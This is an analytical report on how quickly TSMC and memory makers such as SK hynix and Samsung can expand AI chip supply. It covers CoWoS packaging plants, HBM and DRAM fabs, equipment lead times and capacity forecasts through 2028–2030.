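AP8, in Tainan, is the best-documented example of a packaging plant in an existing building. The building belonged to Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker that closed its production line there at the end of 2023. TrendForce (2024) reported that TSMC announced the purchase on 15 August 2024, for NT$17.14 billion (about $530 million). Digital Watch's *TSMC secures key facility for AI server demand* explains that TSMC wanted to avoid the long environmental assessments that a new plant requires.

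TSMC inaugurated the plant on 2 April 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025). Tools were due to start arriving that month, and TrendForce (2025) said mass production could start in the second half of the year. TrendForce's earlier *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) had forecast only small-scale production by the end of 2025. If TSMC kept to either schedule, first production came about 11 to 16 months after the purchase. The plant was operating by June 2026, when Tom's Hardware expected its capacity to exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, a little over two years after the purchase.

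The lead time is somewhat longer when counted from TSMC's decision, because the company must have inspected the building and negotiated the price before August 2024. It is still about half the 28 to 31 months that a new fab takes in Taiwan.

TSMC saved time at AP8 mainly because the building already stood and because a packaging process is easier to qualify, not because the plant needed few tools. TSMC planned to install about 2,000 machines there between April and the end of 2025, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*. Semiconductor Digest gives the same number for a large fab, although the two counts may not include the same kinds of equipment.

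AP8 can't have contributed much to the growth in 2024 and 2025, because TSMC bought it in the middle of that period and was still installing tools at the end. Most of the new capacity must have come from sites that TSMC was already expanding, such as Zhunan, where its AP6B plant received an occupancy permit in December 2024. AP8's main effect comes in 2026. If it reaches 40,000 wafers a month, it alone will have at least as much CoWoS capacity as all of TSMC had at the end of 2024.

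### AP7, a new site

The best general figure for newly built plants comes from Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging. He said that building a CoWoS plant used to take three to five years and now takes one and a half to two, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025). He did not say which events mark the start and end of these periods.

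AP7, on undeveloped land in Chiayi, broadly fits the new range. Builders found archaeological remains on the site of the first phase, a problem that converting an existing building avoids. TSMC went ahead with the second phase, which began to receive tools in late 2025 and was due to start production in 2026. The first phase is due to receive tools in 2026 and start mass production in 2027 (TrendForce (2025)).

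| | AP8, Tainan | AP7 phase 2, Chiayi | AP7 phase 1, Chiayi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Purchase in August 2024 | Site under construction by December 2024 | Site under construction by December 2024 |
| Tools move in | April 2025 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
| First production | Second half of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Product | CoWoS | WMCM | SoIC |

*Planned and reported milestones of two TSMC packaging sites.*

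In March 2025 the press reported that TSMC had brought tool installation at AP7 forward from the end of the year to August. In early December, supply-chain sources said that installation in phase 2 had only recently begun, so TSMC had apparently lost most of the time it hoped to gain.

The first two phases of what may become TSMC's largest packaging site, shown in the last row of the table, are for WMCM and SoIC, so they add no CoWoS capacity. WMCM, or wafer-level multi-chip module, is a packaging method for Apple's processors. SoIC will probably matter more to AI, because Nvidia plans to stack dies in its Feynman generation, but it complements CoWoS rather than replacing it. TSMC has nearly 20 plants in development, and some of the packaging plants among them may not make CoWoS either.

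TSMC has plenty of room to expand in Chiayi. The second part of the city's science park, about 90 hectares with TSMC as the main developer, broke ground in July 2026 (Kuo, 2026, *Chiayi Science Park Phase 2 breaks ground for advanced packaging hub*). A government official said TSMC will build three more packaging plants there (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park*). If TSMC had started on the first of them immediately, that plant would open in the first half of 2028, based on He's figures. A later date is more likely, because roads and utilities are usually built first after a park breaks ground.

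### Ordering the tools

Once a building is ready, the wait for tools determines how quickly TSMC can add capacity. In July 2026, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to be delivered, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). This is consistent with AP8, where the first tools were due about eight months after TSMC bought the building.

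TSMC then has to install and qualify the tools. At AP8, the planned interval from first tools to first production was roughly three to eight months. Together, the two steps take between 10 and 17 months, so the whole lead time of a packaging line is longer than nine months, even in an existing building. With a lead time of one year, a company that doubles its capacity annually needs as much capacity on order as it has installed. If it has to build new plants in one and a half to two years, it needs 1.8 to 3 times its installed capacity on order.

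TSMC used to order well ahead of these deadlines. By October 2024, according to supply-chain sources, it had placed orders for the equipment it would need in 2026, and its suppliers' delivery schedules for 2025 were almost full. In July 2026, by contrast, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and they feared a price war and late deliveries.

As of July 2026, TSMC had therefore not placed firm orders for part of the capacity that the press expects for 2027. That capacity could still open in time, because tools ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 and could be in production before the end of that year. Orders placed after early 2027 would mostly add to output in 2028.

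### Plans up to 2028

TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned CoWoS capacity. In May 2024 it aimed to expand capacity by more than 60% a year through at least 2026, to more than four times the 2023 level (Shilov 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). Growth of 60% a year from 14,500 wafers a month would give about 59,000 at the end of 2026. TSMC passed that level during 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

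A year later the target was growth of 80% a year from 2022 to 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). In spring 2026 TSMC extended the period to 2027 and gave the rate as more than 80% a year. He repeated this in September and said he expected strong growth to continue through 2029, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans Kaohsiung site expansion to boost semiconductor testing efficiency*.

At 80% a year, extending the period from four years to five raises the total growth in capacity from 10.5-fold to 18.9-fold. But the rate is an average that includes the very fast growth of 2024, so capacity won't necessarily grow by 80% in 2027. The rate also can't be converted into a number of wafers, because TSMC has not said how much capacity it had in 2022.

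Only the press has published absolute numbers, and its estimates for 2026 have changed a great deal. The earliest estimate in the table below is from Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, written just after TSMC bought the Innolux plant. The latest two are from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a machine-assisted summary of a Taiwanese report.

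| Date of estimate | Capacity in 2026 (wafers a month) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | Chen and Shen |
| October 2024 | 100,000–120,000, possibly 140,000–150,000 | TrendForce |
| December 2024 | 90,000 | TrendForce |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, below the two latest estimates. Its figure may be lower because it is older. The lower end matches the report of December 2024, and Epoch AI had little reason to update the figure, since its published series stops at the end of 2025. OSATs don't explain the difference, because the June estimate counts their 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month separately.

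The later estimates probably reflect TSMC's current plans better, but they come from investors and unnamed industry sources, whose estimates have been too high before. In October 2024 the press expected 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, more than the 65,000 to 75,000 that Epoch AI now uses. A range of 100,000 to 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 seems reasonable, which means capacity would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 during the year.

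For 2027, Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. That is consistent with a TrendForce forecast that TSMC will expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, if the starting point is 130,000. It also fits TSMC's own growth rate, which implies an 18.9-fold increase from the end of 2022. Capacity would then have been about 10,600 wafers a month at the end of 2022, which is plausible because Epoch AI's series gives 14,500 a year later.

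The estimate for the end of 2028 is 260,000. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives the same figures as AsiaAI.FYI, but both rely on the Taiwanese press, so they count as one source. Doubling from 130,000 to 260,000 in two years means growing by a factor of 1.41 a year. If capacity at the end of 2026 is only 100,000, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.61 a year to reach 260,000.

| Year | Capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | Growth in capacity | Output over the year (wafers) | Growth in output |
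|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.87 times | 645,000 | 2.07 times |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.86 times | 1,200,000 | 1.86 times |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 1.54 times | 1,980,000 | 1.65 times |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.30 times | 2,760,000 | 1.39 times |

*A path through the higher press estimates, treating the 2027 figure as year-end capacity.*

On this path TSMC adds capacity for 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month each year from 2026 to 2028, about twice what it added in 2025, so the percentage growth falls. Even these additions look ambitious compared with one spending forecast. Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expect TSMC's capital spending on advanced packaging to grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2027, or by about half in total, while the yearly additions more than double. Both can be true only if a unit of capacity becomes much cheaper or if TSMC paid for much of the new capacity before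 2026.

A lack of demand doesn't explain the slowdown so far. In June 2026 investors put the shortfall in CoWoS supply at about 20% and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. In July Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But TSMC gains little from packaging lines that have no dies or memory to package, and it expects its output of advanced wafers to grow much more slowly than CoWoS has.

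TSMC could also exceed the figure of 260,000. If it wants another newly built plant to produce by the end of 2028, it can decide as late as the end of 2026 or the middle of 2027. For a line in an existing building, it can order the tools in the second half of 2027. A scenario could therefore still hold if it needs more packaging in 2028 than the press now expects, but not if it needs another American fab that year, because it is already too late to build one in time.

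### Fewer accelerators per wafer

Accelerator output grows more slowly than CoWoS wafer output because the packages are getting larger. The industry measures package size in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a scanner can print in a single exposure, 858 square millimetres. TSMC already makes packages with 5.5-reticle interposers in volume and plans 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

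TSMC could double its CoWoS wafer capacity without packaging more accelerators if interposers grow. If every accelerator at the end of 2026 uses a square interposer of 5.5 reticles (4,719 square millimetres, or about 69 millimetres a side), ten fit on a 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre margin. Ignoring defects, TSMC could then make 1.3 million packages a month from 130,000 wafers. If every accelerator at the end of 2028 uses 9.5 reticles (8,151 square millimetres, or about 90 millimetres a side), only five fit, and TSMC would need 260,000 wafers a month to make the same number of packages.

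The real effect will be smaller, because designers will keep ordering some smaller packages. If half of the wafers in 2028 still carried the 5.5-reticle size, TSMC could make 1.95 million packages a month, 1.5 times as many as in 2026.

Larger packages reduce the supply of computing power less than the number of accelerators, since each package holds more silicon. In the example where every accelerator moves to the larger size, the total area of finished interposers grows by 1.73 times over two years, or about 1.3 times a year. That is less than the twofold growth in wafers because large squares waste more of a round wafer. The roadmap also pairs both sizes with up to 12 HBM stacks, so designers could use most of the extra space for logic. Interposer area is therefore a better measure than the number of accelerators for testing a scenario's growth rate, and the number of wafers slightly overstates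 growth.

TSMC wants to reduce the waste by replacing the round wafer with a square panel, a method it calls CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate). Industry sources cited by TrendForce expect a panel of 310 by 310 millimetres to carry nine to twelve chips, compared with four on a wafer. These figures are presumably for very large packages. TSMC plans pilot production for mid-2027. TrendForce expects full mass production in 2028 or 2029, while Tom's Hardware places CoPoS in the 2030s, so the method will probably add little to the supply of accelerators before 2029.

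## How long memory makers take to add high-bandwidth memory

A memory maker can probably raise its output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) within about a year by adding stacking equipment and converting lines that make ordinary DRAM. A new DRAM fab in South Korea takes two to three years from approval to its first wafers. Conversion seems to have supplied much of the growth in 2024 and 2025, but it can't continue for long, because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM and both kinds of memory are now scarce.

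### From DRAM wafer to HBM stack

HBM starts in a DRAM fab, much like the memory for phones and servers. The dies also need through-silicon vias (TSVs), microscopic holes with electrodes that connect one layer to the next. Each die can have thousands, according to SK hynix. The maker then stacks 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base logic die, joins them, fills the gaps between them and tests the result. SK hynix fills the gaps by injecting a liquid that hardens around the circuits, according to its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). This method removes heat better than the alternative, a film between the dies.

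The share of stacks that work falls as layers are added. If each layer had a 99% chance of working (an illustrative figure), 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks. The TSVs also take up room on each die. Both effects help explain why HBM uses so many wafers.

Customers must then approve the memory, which can delay a supplier whose factory is ready. For HBM4, the newest generation, Nvidia and others want each connection to carry about 11 gigabits a second. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in March that suppliers were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields and that Micron was behind SK hynix and Samsung.

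A memory maker can produce DRAM wafers at one site and stack and test the chips at another. The wafers require a fab with extensive cleanroom space, but stacking and testing are packaging work, and the maker can add lines for them in existing buildings, as TSMC does for CoWoS.

### Growth without new fabs

SK hynix earned 56.4% of the world's HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to its prospectus. After 2021, the company did not start up another new Korean fab until that same quarter, when M15X in Cheongju received its first wafers, so its HBM growth in 2024 and 2025 must have come mostly from existing buildings. In April 2024 it was already adding TSV capacity at M15, a Cheongju fab that dates from 2018.

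Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the world HBM market grew from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth. The quarterly figures are uncertain, and higher prices may explain part of the rise. But no company could have built a fab in those nine months, so at least some of the increase shows how quickly HBM output can grow when suitable buildings and DRAM lines already exist.

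Once their existing buildings are full, memory makers also need new ones for stacking. SK hynix is building a packaging plant called P&T7 in Cheongju, on a site of about 231,000 square metres. TrendForce reported that construction would start in April 2026 and that the plant would be fully operational by the end of 2027, about 20 months later. The prospectus gives that end date only for completing construction, so volume production may not start until 2028. Either way, the schedule roughly matches the one and a half to two years that TSMC gives for a new CoWoS plant.

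### New DRAM fabs

M15X took about 22 months from SK hynix's decision to build a DRAM fab to the first wafers. According to KED Global, the excavation was already complete when the company made that decision, so builders could start on the structure straight away. SK hynix first announced M15X in September 2022, with work due to begin the following month (ETNews' *Begins expansion of fab M15X in Cheongju next month* (2022)). The fab was then meant to make NAND flash, the memory in storage drives. SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023, when the memory market was weak, and in April 2024 its board decided that the building would make DRAM instead.

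The cleanroom opened in October 2025, 18 months after the decision and a month before the planned completion date. SK hynix described "two years of construction" on its earnings call that month (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"*, 2025), which presumably includes earlier work on the site. TrendForce reported that DRAM production was planned to start in February 2026, and according to the prospectus, wafers entered the fab that quarter.

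Volume output starts later than wafer input because the wafers must first go through the whole process and then stacking. In May 2024, SK hynix planned to start mass production in the third quarter of 2026 (copy of its briefing on TechPowerUp). M15X has ramped up quickly. The initial target was 10,000 wafers a month (TrendForce), and SK hynix opened a second cleanroom in March 2026, with tools moving in about two months early (Wang, *SK Hynix reportedly advances M15X ramp, opens second cleanroom ahead of schedule*). In October, SK hynix (2026) said M15X would reach maximum capacity by the end of the year, less than 12 months after the first wafers went in. TSMC's rule of thumb is that a ramp-up takes one to two years.

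The first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, is a better guide to how long a new site takes. SK hynix's board approved it in July 2024 (TrendForce, *SK hynix Approves USD 6.8 Billion Investment for its First Fab*, 2024). Construction began in February 2025, a week after the city gave permission (The Korea Times, 2025). In February 2026, SK hynix moved the opening of the first cleanroom from May 2027 to February 2027, which is 24 months after groundbreaking and 31 months after approval. If wafers follow four months later, as at M15X, the lead time from approval will be about 35 months.

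Even this leaves out some preparation. Three months before the board approved the fab, SK hynix already had a completion date for it and had settled compensation for the land, and contractors had finished 26% of the groundwork for the wider site. A memory maker without a prepared site would need longer.

| Plant | Decision or announcement | Groundbreaking | Cleanroom opens | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
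| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 (as a DRAM fab) | April 2024, on an excavated site | October 2025 | Wafer input in first quarter of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | July 2024 | February 2025 | February 2027 (planned) | 2027 (planned) |
| SK hynix Yongin, second fab | August 2026 | – | 2029 (planned) | – |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, first line | – | – | – | Late 2028 (press report) |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, second line | – | – | – | 2029 or 2030 (press report) |
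| SK hynix P&T7, Cheongju (packaging) | – | April 2026 (planned) | – | End of 2027 or later |
| SK hynix Indiana (packaging) | April 2024 | August 2026 | October 2028 (planned) | Third quarter of 2029 (planned) |

*Milestones of memory fabs and HBM packaging plants, as of October 2026. A dash means no date is given here.*

The date for Yongin's second fab comes from TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). SK hynix approved M17, a flash-memory fab in Cheongju, at the same board meeting. M17 adds no HBM, but its schedule is a useful check on Yongin's. Evertiq's *SK hynix invests 38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026) gives February 2027 for groundbreaking and December 2028 for the cleanroom. That is 22 months, close to Yongin's 24.

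Samsung's dates are less certain because they come from Korean press reports relayed by a blog, Borecraft. The blog puts the combined output of the two P5 lines at around 600,000 wafers a month, but that includes flash memory and logic chips as well as DRAM. Samsung plans to build the second line as an exact copy of the first so that customers don't have to approve its products again. That could shorten the ramp-up but not the construction.

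The table is a guide to how long memory plants take to build. It is a poor basis for adding up what will open by 2029, because Samsung's P4, also at Pyeongtaek, and Micron's fab in Idaho and packaging plant in Singapore should add to the supply too.

An approved building is also a much smaller commitment than a working fab. At M15X, the building costs 5.3 trillion won, about a quarter of the planned investment of more than 20 trillion. Most of the rest pays for equipment. SK hynix has committed about 31 trillion won to two shells and six cleanrooms for Yongin's first fab, excluding equipment. The February decision gives it until the end of 2030 to spend most of this money. Groundwork for the second shell began only in April 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*. The company can therefore still slow down if demand weakens,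 and it said in October that it would adjust the size and timing of its investment to the market.

### Indiana, a packaging plant on a fab's schedule

SK hynix's plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, will only stack, package and test HBM, but it will take at least as long as a fab. The company announced the plant on 3 April 2024 (Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park*). Mass production was due in the second half of 2028 (Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix to invest $3.87 billion*).

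SK hynix held the groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026, almost 29 months after the announcement. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Indiana Packaging Plant, Eyes HBM4E by 3Q29* (2026), the cleanroom is due to be completed in October 2028 and mass production is due to start in the third quarter of 2029. On that schedule, the project will take more than five years from announcement to mass production. The prospectus dates the announcement to December 2024, which would reduce the total to a little over four and a half years, about the same as for TSMC's Arizona fabs.

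Mass production has slipped by roughly a year. In July 2026 the prospectus still said that the plant would "commence operations" in the second half of 2028. That may have meant the cleanroom, which is still due to open then. Groundwork had apparently begun by April, when TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026) relayed a Korean report that construction had started.

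Nearly half of the five years had passed before the official groundbreaking, and SK hynix probably didn't use all of that time for design and permits. But the remaining schedule is also long, with about 26 months from groundbreaking to the cleanroom and another 9 to 11 months to start production. Exyte's figure for building an American fab is 24 months, and SK hynix expects to finish P&T7 in Cheongju in 20 months. The short lead times of packaging plants therefore seem to depend on an existing industrial site, experienced builders and fast permits as well as on simpler equipment.

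SK hynix's Indiana plant will package DRAM wafers made in Korea, so it won't relieve a shortage of wafers. It could eventually package several hundred thousand a year. If the company's Korean fabs can't supply that many on top of what its Korean packaging plants need, the Indiana plant will move some stacking to America without adding much HBM.

### How fast supply has grown

Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a rise by a factor of 1.9. This rise reflects changes in both price and volume. Volume grew by a factor of 1.8 if the average price per gigabyte rose by 10%, or 2.2 if it fell by 10%. Either is possible, because prices differ between generations of HBM and the market moved to newer ones during the year.

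Growth slowed during 2025. The market was 2.6 times as large in the first quarter as a year earlier, but only about 1.5 times as large in the fourth. The quarterly figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough that a scenario extending the annual growth rate of 1.9 times probably starts from a faster pace than the market had at the end of the year.

HBM purchases by the four big US designers of AI chips rose by a factor of 2.6, from about $12 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. The whole HBM market didn't quite double, so part of that growth came from the designers taking a larger share. By the end of 2025 they were buying almost all HBM, so from now on their supply can grow only about as fast as total production.

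Volume figures are rare, but the size of the 2026 market can be estimated from Chiam and colleagues. They calculate that 27.7 billion gigabits would be about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. Total HBM demand would then be about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, which is about 9% of all DRAM demand, measured in bits. That is enough for 15 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, the amount in Nvidia's B300. Output may be lower than demand, and a growth rate can't be calculated without a matching figure for 2025.

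SK hynix has lowered its long-term forecast for HBM growth. In April 2024 it expected more than 60% a year. By early 2026 it was working with 33% a year from 2025 to 2030, according to TrendForce. Some slowdown is natural in a market that has become much larger, and growth of 33% a year would still make it about four times as large in 2030 as in 2025. But SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said customers were asking SK hynix for 60 to 100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026.

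Memory per accelerator is still rising. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Google and Amazon are moving from 8-layer to 12-layer stacks. If memory per accelerator rises by 50% and HBM supply by 60%, designers can make only 7% more accelerators.

Designers can put less of this memory in each accelerator, and some seem to be doing so. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese-language account of SK hynix's October earnings call, reports that customers are choosing 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones. According to SK hynix's management, these customers want more stacks from the same total capacity so that they can build more accelerators. The same dies then make one and a half times as many stacks, each with a third less memory. Moving from HBM4 to HBM4E at the same time makes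 up for much of the loss, because each HBM4E die holds more. The same memory supply can therefore support more accelerators, but each has less memory than its designers originally planned.

### What conversion costs

In 2024 SK hynix said that HBM needs at least twice the capacity of ordinary DRAM for the same output. Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at roughly three, and expect it to be nearly four for HBM4 and higher still for HBM4E. The HBM4 ratio is becoming more relevant because SK hynix expects HBM4 to overtake the previous generation in the last quarter of 2026. A line that moves from a ratio of three to four makes 25% fewer bits of HBM from the same number of wafers.

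At these ratios, HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM bits but 22 to 28% of the industry's wafer capacity. For each extra gigabyte of HBM that a maker produces by converting a line, it gives up three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. From these figures, one can estimate how many times the industry could double its HBM output before it ran out of DRAM lines to convert.

| HBM output compared with 2026 | Ordinary DRAM left, no new capacity | Ordinary DRAM left, capacity grows 25% a year |
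|---|---|---|
| 2 times, after one year | 62–71% | 96–103% |
| 4 times, after two years | 0–14% | 63–86% |
| 8 times, after three years | None; HBM target out of reach | 0–21% |

*Supply of ordinary DRAM as a percentage of 2026, if HBM output doubles every year. The higher figures use a ratio of three and the lower ones a ratio of four. At a ratio of four, where the table shows 0%, the industry would also miss the HBM target.*

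The calculation generously assumes that every DRAM line in the world can make HBM. The 25% in the last column is close to what SK hynix's finance chief expects for 2027, when he forecasts DRAM market growth in the mid-20s per cent. If capacity grows that fast, the industry could double HBM output once with little effect on other users by putting almost all of its new capacity into HBM. A second doubling would remove between a seventh and more than a third of the ordinary DRAM supply, and a third doubling would remove most or all of it.

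Phones and computers would share that loss with AI servers, which also need ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's next generation has 1,536 gigabytes of it, compared with 512 for each older Grace processor. By January 2026, the present shortage had already slowed data centre construction and raised phone and PC prices, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026).

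Weaker sales of phones and computers would free production lines for HBM, but those lines would make only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. Switching those lines to HBM would meet 20 to 27% of that demand. A 10% fall, which is more likely, would add enough HBM to meet 8 to 11%, and they think that memory makers have already planned for that.

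Suppliers also have less reason to convert lines to HBM than they had in 2024. HBM used to earn much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but ordinary DRAM prices have risen so much that its margins now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. A chip designer who wants more HBM probably has to pay more, and most of the next round of price negotiations will affect supply only from 2027.

### How long the shortage could last

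SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said so at the groundbreaking in Indiana (The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026)). The company repeated the forecast in October and attributed the shortage to the difficulty of the newest processes and the time needed to build new plants. On the October call, management said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply.

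SK hynix has an operating margin of 80% and an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts, so its forecast needs some support. Part of that support comes from its long-term agreements with 14 large customers, which usually run for five years and cover more than half of its total capacity in 2027 and 2028. According to 董, the agreements include deposits. The company also makes the stronger claim that its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that this includes volumes still under negotiation, so those buyers could still withdraw. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that the memory industry goes through recurring periods of oversupply.

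The construction dates also suggest a long shortage. SK hynix's M15X will be full by the end of 2026, and only the first of the company's six Yongin cleanrooms is due in early 2027. Samsung's first P5 line will open in late 2028, and Yongin's second fab will get its cleanroom in 2029. After a ramp-up of one to two years, those two plants would reach full output between late 2029 and 2031.

Yongin's first fab is the most important of these for the next few years. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX* expects it to raise SK hynix's total capacity by roughly 60% by 2030. That averages only 11 to 14% a year. SK hynix earns 29% of world DRAM revenue, so if its share of capacity is similar and the 60% applies to DRAM, the fab would add about 17% to the world's DRAM capacity.

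HBM can grow faster than that because it can take most of the new space. With a three-year lead time, growing 33% a year requires adding 1.35 times the installed HBM capacity, or 30 to 38% of current world DRAM capacity. Two fabs the size of Yongin's first would be enough. Doubling HBM every year without converting more DRAM capacity to HBM would require adding seven times the installed HBM capacity, which is more than one and a half times current world DRAM capacity.

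Memory makers have little time left to change the supply before 2030. If a Korean company approved another fab in January 2027 and built it at Yongin's pace, it would start processing wafers around the end of 2029.

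## How TSMC found more 3-nanometre output in 2026 without new fabs

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned about $13 billion from N3 wafers, almost twice as much as a year earlier, although none of the N3 fabs it announced this year had opened. Higher prices may explain part of the rise, but TSMC clearly made many more wafers in its existing buildings. AI designers also took over wafers that used to be made into phone and computer chips. They can't do that for long, because AI products may use 86% of N3 output in 2027. From then on, their N3 supply can grow only slightly faster than total N3 output.

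### Why AI chips moved to N3 at the same time

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023. At first, most went into phones and computers, and the main customers were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. Most accelerators were still made on the N5 family of processes.

In 2026 the main accelerator designers moved to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, at almost the same time. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh and eighth generations of TPU and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD already used N3 for its MI350X and will use it for parts of the MI400. Nvidia's Vera processor and the newest network switches also need N3 wafers, so a data centre requires more N3 capacity than its accelerators alone.

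Chiam and colleagues say this shift caught TSMC "flat-footed". The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC also had no plan to expand N3 capacity for a second wave of customers.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the shortage. In July a Deutsche Bank analyst told TSMC that his team assumed demand at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50%. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big".

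### How much output rose

Epoch AI estimates wafer numbers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price per wafer, $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5. Its estimates end in 2025, but TSMC still reports revenue by node, so the same method gives a rough figure for 2026.

| Quarter | N3 revenue | N3 wafers | N5 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $1.5 billion | 72,000 | 347,000 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.8 billion | 139,000 | 370,000 |
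| Q3 2024 | $4.0 billion | 201,000 | 363,000 |
| Q4 2024 | $6.0 billion | 300,000 | 453,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $4.9 billion | 244,000 | 442,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $6.0 billion | 302,000 | 533,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $6.6 billion | 332,000 | 617,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 billion | 400,000 | 576,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $7.6 billion | 380,000 | 630,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $10.2 billion | 510,000 | 640,000 |
| Q3 2026 | $13.1 billion | 650,000 | 630,000 |

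*TSMC's N3 and N5 output. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are Epoch AI's. Those for 2026 use the same prices and assume that wafers bring in 85% of TSMC's revenue, as in the last quarter of 2025. If prices have risen, the 2026 wafer counts are too high.*

N3 output rose from about 710,000 wafers in 2024 to 1.28 million in 2025, a factor of 1.8. Much of that growth came from capacity TSMC had ordered years before, because N3 had entered volume production only in late 2022 and its fabs were still ramping up.

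TSMC also made better use of its lines. Combined N3 and N5 output grew by about half in 2025, while TSMC puts the average growth of their combined capacity at 25% a year. N3 shipments fell by 19% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, which suggests that some lines had spare capacity after the peak season for phones. A year later, they fell by only about 5%. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and again in April and July, TSMC named higher utilisation as one reason for its rising overall gross margin.

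Growth in 2026 is harder to estimate. N3 revenue in the first three quarters was about 1.76 times that of the same quarters of 2025. If the average price rose by 10%, the number of wafers was about 1.6 times as high.

The model that Chiam and colleagues published in March implies slower growth. It assigns 437,000 N3 wafers to phones in 2026 and a little over 40% of N3 output to products other than AI. If phones use three quarters of that non-AI output, TSMC makes roughly 1.4 to 1.5 million N3 wafers in the year, about 1.2 times SemiAnalysis's own estimate for 2025. TSMC may since have exceeded the model's assumptions. Its inventory also fell from 87 days to 82, so some of the wafers it sold in the third quarter may have come from stock. The growth factor for the year is probably between 1.2 and 1.8.

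### Where the extra wafers came from

| Source of slack | Size | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Converting N5 tools to N3 | Not disclosed | Probably less than 9 to 12 months |
| Higher productivity | Not disclosed, probably a few per cent | Probably a few months |
| Moving work between N7, N5 and N3 | Not disclosed | Probably a few months |
| Wafers from phones | 22,000 to 109,000 wafers in 2026 | One pass through the fab |
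| Packaging by OSATs | 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month | 10 to 17 months for a new line |
| Packaging with Intel's EMIB-T | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

*Sources of slack in 2026. The first four add N3 wafers for AI and the last two add packaging. The lead times for the first three are estimates.*

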